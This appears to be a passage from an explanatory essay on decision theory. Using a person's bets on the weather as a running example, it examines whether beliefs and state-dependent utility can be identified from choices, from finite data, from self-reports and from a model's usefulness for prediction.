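If bets on the weather can't separate the two descriptions of Fay, perhaps other choices can. Suppose a forecaster she trusts completely puts the chance of rain at 1/2. On the steady description, she should now swap the tickets one for one. On the taxi description, she should still want two dry tickets for each rain ticket, because she already thought the chance was 1/2.

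This criterion counts a disagreement as real when the two sides would predict different behaviour in some possible choice. It treats the square-root agent and the fourth-root notation as one description, and Fay's beliefs as an open question. But interpreting the new choice requires new assumptions. If Fay still wants two dry tickets, the observer who favours the steady description can say that she did not fully believe the forecaster. We can use the result against him only if we have a separate way to find out whom she trusts.

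Another approach is to let Fay influence the weather. Dekel and Lipman's agent could pay to make one state more likely, and the economist Jacques Drèze developed a theory of such choices. Suppose Fay values each additional dollar equally within each kind of weather and has the same amount of money whether or not it rains. Suppose also that she can pay for a machine that raises the chance of rain by ten percentage points.

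| Money in hand | Steady description | Taxi description | Taxi description, if she also dislikes rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dollars | Pays 0 | Pays 1 | Pays 0 |
| 32 dollars | Pays 0 | Pays 2 | Pays 1 |

The last column assumes that rain itself is as bad for her as losing 16 dollars in dry weather. Her bets could not reveal this dislike, because she gets the same weather whichever tickets she holds. So an observer who offers the machine only once, when she has 16 dollars, may wrongly conclude that a dollar is worth the same to her in all weather. He should check whether her payment changes with how much money she has. On the steady description, her payment would stay the same even if she liked rain, because rain would be worth the same number of dollars to her at either level.

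That prediction assumes that her utility is linear in money. If each extra dollar adds less utility, then under either description a person who likes rain will pay more for it when she is richer. The curve has the same shape under both descriptions, so the observer can first use bets to find it. He must still assume that Fay's beliefs and values are the same when she runs the machine as when she trades tickets. In Savage's theory, an agent cannot affect which state occurs, so the theory alone does not justify that assumption. Likewise, gambles reveal the shape of vNM utility only if the agent follows expected utility theory, and Alaoui and Penta's yardstick separates the value of money from a dislike of risk only if that yardstick is neutral.

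### What a finite set of choices can establish

Even when a utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, estimates that fit every choice observed so far need not approach it as the data grow. *Recovering utility* gives a counterexample that uses only changes of zero and unit.

Suppose an agent averages the square roots of sums between 0 and 100. After *k* choices, the analyst reports the function

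*u*ₖ(*x*) = 1 − (10 − √*x*)/(10*k*).

Each of these functions is the square root with a different zero and unit, so each fits every choice perfectly. Their highest value is always 1, but the value of an empty purse is 0 when *k* is 1, 0.9 when *k* is 10 and 0.99 when *k* is 100. As *k* grows, the functions approach a flat line, which represents an agent that doesn't care what it gets.

An analyst can avoid this by giving the smallest sum a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1. With that convention, *Recovering utility* proves that the estimated utility functions approach the true one if the agent prefers more money to less and the analyst's estimated rankings approach the agent's true ranking. The result holds for expected utility and several more general theories. The paper also describes a sequence of choices between pairs of options that would make the estimated rankings approach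 the true one.

A further theorem allows for mistakes, as long as the agent's chance of picking the better option exceeds one half by some fixed margin. Utility here is measured by the certainty equivalent of an uncertain payment. If the payments depend on two states and small changes in them never change the certainty equivalent too sharply, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the number of choices. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many choices, though the actual error may fall faster.

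An observer can approximate a utility function closely without learning whether it is concave. A curve can stay within a thousandth of the square root function everywhere and still have tiny convex stretches. An observer can learn from finitely many choices that any departure from concavity is small, but not that there is none. Under expected utility theory, however, a single choice can refute concavity.

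### Evidence other than choices

An observer could ask Fay how likely she thinks rain is. If she says "one half" and complains about the price of taxis, most people would accept the taxi description.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that facts about the brain cannot refute economic models, because the models predict choices and make no claims about what happens in the brain. In their view, psychology may give an economist ideas for a model, but the model must be tested against choices. Colin Camerer replied in *The Case for Mindful Economics* (2008) that measurements of how people think can help economists choose between models and make better predictions.

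In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend the view that preferences and beliefs are real mental states, comparable to unobservable entities in physics such as electrons. A physicist infers an electron from the traces it leaves without thinking that the electron is nothing but those traces. Dietrich and List do not think economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states, so one can accept their view without giving much weight to brain scans.

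In an example from Meacham and Weisberg, Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and thinks a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still chooses the plan that keeps her safe. A theorem that derives beliefs and utilities from preferences assigns him the ones he had before the blow.

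A defender of choice-only evidence can reply that desires with no influence on choice are not desires. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an extra assumption about how minds work, which a representation theorem does not supply, and they think it is a poor one. Beliefs are connected with fear, memory and perception as well as with action, and many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. These other connections could also provide evidence about what Fay believes.

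Dekel and Lipman take a position between the two camps. They agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that an implausible account of how people think cannot refute a model of their choices, but they argue that it can lower our confidence in the model's predictions about choices we have not yet seen.

The best objection to evidence of this kind is that it also needs interpreting. Fay may say "one half" because she has no idea, as people often do when they call something fifty-fifty. Reports of well-being raise the same problem when used as a scale for welfare. Gilboa describes studies from the 1970s in which Richard Easterlin found almost no correlation between income and reported well-being over a person's life, but a positive one among people of the same generation at a given time. Easterlin attributed the difference to people's aspirations rising as they get richer. A graph of reported well-being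 against income is nearly flat for the first comparison and rises for the second. If his explanation is right, we cannot tell from the reports alone which graph shows how much good the money does.

Gilboa questions whether people's reports measure well-being at all if they are made relative to aspirations. Lottery winners and people who had become paraplegic reported returning to their normal levels of well-being within a year, but would the winners be willing to change places? In 2004, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking people how they had spent their day and ranking the activities by pleasantness. This measure does not depend on aspirations, but it ignores what an experience means to a person. Having children may look like a loss if we count the hours spent on chores and worry, but few parents would agree that it is one.

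These difficulties are a reason to compare several kinds of evidence rather than discard them all. If Fay's stated probability, the forecast she read that morning and her complaints about taxis all agree, an observer who keeps the steady description must explain each one away.

### Help with prediction and explanation

Dekel and Lipman judge a model partly by what people can do with it. Saying that a man buys insurance because he dislikes risk is a better explanation than saying he likes insurance policies, because it also leads to predictions about his investments. Dekel and Lipman would sometimes prefer a less accurate model if its account of how people decide is more believable and so easier to trust in new situations.

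In one thought experiment, a black box is given a menu and all other relevant facts, and always predicts correctly what a person will choose. An economist who wanted to design the best possible auction could not do much with it, because without knowing what produced the answers, she would have to try every possible auction, one at a time.

The taxi description of Fay is useful in this way because it includes a reason for how she trades tickets. If she buys a car, she will no longer need taxis, so we should expect her to start swapping rain tickets for dry ones one for one. The steady description gives no reason to expect any change. We could not have predicted the change from the formula for state-dependent utility either, since it contains only the numbers 4/3 and 2/3.

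Usefulness can also favour one of two strictly equivalent formulations, although Gilboa and colleagues grant that the data can't. If 78 per cent of people make choices that fit utility maximisation, the same 78 per cent satisfy the equivalent conditions on choices. But someone who finds it absurd that people maximise a function may readily accept that their choices are mostly transitive, and a theorem shows that person that the economist is assuming little more than that.

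Gilboa and colleagues give a historical case. Between 1948 and 1951, leading economists including Samuelson doubted that expected utility deserved special status among theories of risk. Savage persuaded them, largely by letter, with arguments about the conditions behind the formula. No one could yet compare the theory's record with its rivals' because economists had not yet built the applications. Gilboa and colleagues think such arguments also help when every available theory has known failures, or when nobody can run the right test. For example, an experimenter can't reproduce in a laboratory the stress of a trader with a fortune at stake.

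Critics can object that usefulness depends on the user. A theorist may find it convenient to average square roots, while an insurer may prefer certainty equivalents, but they agree about the agent. When a description is useful because it leads to a new prediction, as with Fay's car, observers can check that prediction. If she buys the car and still wants two dry tickets for every rain ticket, the taxi story was wrong, even if it seemed helpful.
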